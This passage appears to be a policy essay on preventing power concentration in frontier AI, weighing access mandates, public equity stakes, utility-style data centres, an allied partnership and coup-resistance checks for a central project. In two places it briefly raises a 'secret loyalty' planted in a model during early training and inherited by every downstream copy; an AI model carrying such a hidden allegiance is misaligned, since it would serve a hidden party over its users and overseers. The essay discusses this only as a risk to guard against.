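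One company could still pull far ahead once AI starts improving itself. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. These rules would limit the company's lead without merging AI projects. But they would spread capable models more widely, increasing the risk of misuse and theft, and they would work only if the government could find out what the leader's best model was.

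### Public stakes without control

The US government can own part of a company without running it. In 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and took no board seat. Trump told TIME he might do something similar with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5 per cent stake, while Anthropic had held no such talks.

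Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would put any public shares in AI companies in a separate public fund. The shares would carry limited or no voting rights, and ministries that regulate or buy AI would not help manage them. Companies might welcome this arrangement because giving up a few per cent of their shares could cost them less than strict regulation. Kalash therefore wants a firm rule that public ownership does not protect companies from competition law, liability or safety regulation.

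A small stake of this kind would give the public a share of the profits but would do almost nothing to prevent abuse. A shareholder without votes can't inspect or stop a model. The stake could even weaken existing regulation. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, 5 per cent would be worth $70 billion. If regulators halted its best model and the company lost a fifth of its value, the public fund would lose $14 billion. With the half share that Senator Sanders wants, the loss would be $140 billion, and politicians who had promised voters a dividend would have a strong reason to let the model run.

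*Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) describes a proposal for a fund that would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. Seven commissioners from both parties would run it. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so no branch could choose them alone. But they would be responsible for both public safety and the fund's solvency, and these duties could conflict if someone proposed halting a model. By Madison's reasoning, the most important question then would be whether the president could dismiss them.

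### Sharing the work among several bodies

Other designs divide the work instead of the profits. Schneier and Sanders would have public laboratories develop the models, and local or regional bodies own the data centres that run them, like water or electricity utilities. They mainly want AI to serve the public better, but the split would also stop the head of the laboratories from controlling all the compute. To act as a check, the utilities would need a legal right to refuse computing jobs and enough information to know when to do so.

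Forethought sketches a central project that would do only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would make exclusive access less likely. It would not protect against a secret loyalty planted in the first stage, because every company would receive a model that already had it, although more people would have a chance to find it. As an alternative, Forethought suggests letting several companies train their own models but requiring a central body's approval to build anything significantly more capable, which is close to the permits in the Sanders and Casar bill.

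Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partners would start with a pilot project, gradually increase their investment depending on the results, and then bring in the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with rival states would come last. An international agency would inspect AI developers, and countries that refused to regulate AI to its standards couldn't import advanced chips. Belfield expects the partnership to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by technology companies or by one country.

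The partnership's main advantage as a check is that the allies would have bargaining power. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, and some of those companies are in allied countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments an American president can't dismiss. But refusing to supply parts would mostly affect future chips, and a president could spend years misusing the chips already installed. The allies would have a faster check if some of the data centres were on their territory or if they held some of the keys to the chips. The final stage is also risky because, once the partnership has absorbed every other project, no outside developer would have comparable models.

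### Checks that a central project would still need

If governments do centralise, Forethought advises them to make the project as resistant to coups as they can. Its proposals and Aschenbrenner's suggest several safeguards:

- The Senate confirms the project's senior officials, and the legislature has its own technical experts.
- The project discloses its models' capabilities and its analysis of their risks to people outside it.
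- The law forbids the project to buy political advertising, invest in the media or lobby.
- No one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Forethought's advice to buy military AI from more than one supplier is hard to combine with a single project. Two contractors can build separate weapons, but if both start from the same government model, both may inherit any hidden loyalty it has. Independent auditors would also be scarce. Many of the people who can examine a frontier model today learned how at a rival developer or at an organisation that tests models from several developers. A central project would employ most of them, so the government would have to pay for an independent group and give it enough compute to keep up with the project.

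Forethought also asks what would make a very powerful project obey its checks. A private company loses customers to its rivals if it stops selling its models, but a public monopoly shares its models only because a rule requires it to, and its leaders may be able to change that rule. Forethought had not seen any plan that it considered close to robust enough.

The rule would be harder to change if the project had a fixed term, as Roman dictators did, and Congress had to vote for any extension. Opponents could then end the project by blocking an extension, which is easier than passing a law to close it. But a legal deadline wouldn't stop a president whose AI already controlled the army. The deadline would be more likely to hold if the project's chips also stopped working on that date unless judges, legislators and allied governments renewed the chips' licences.
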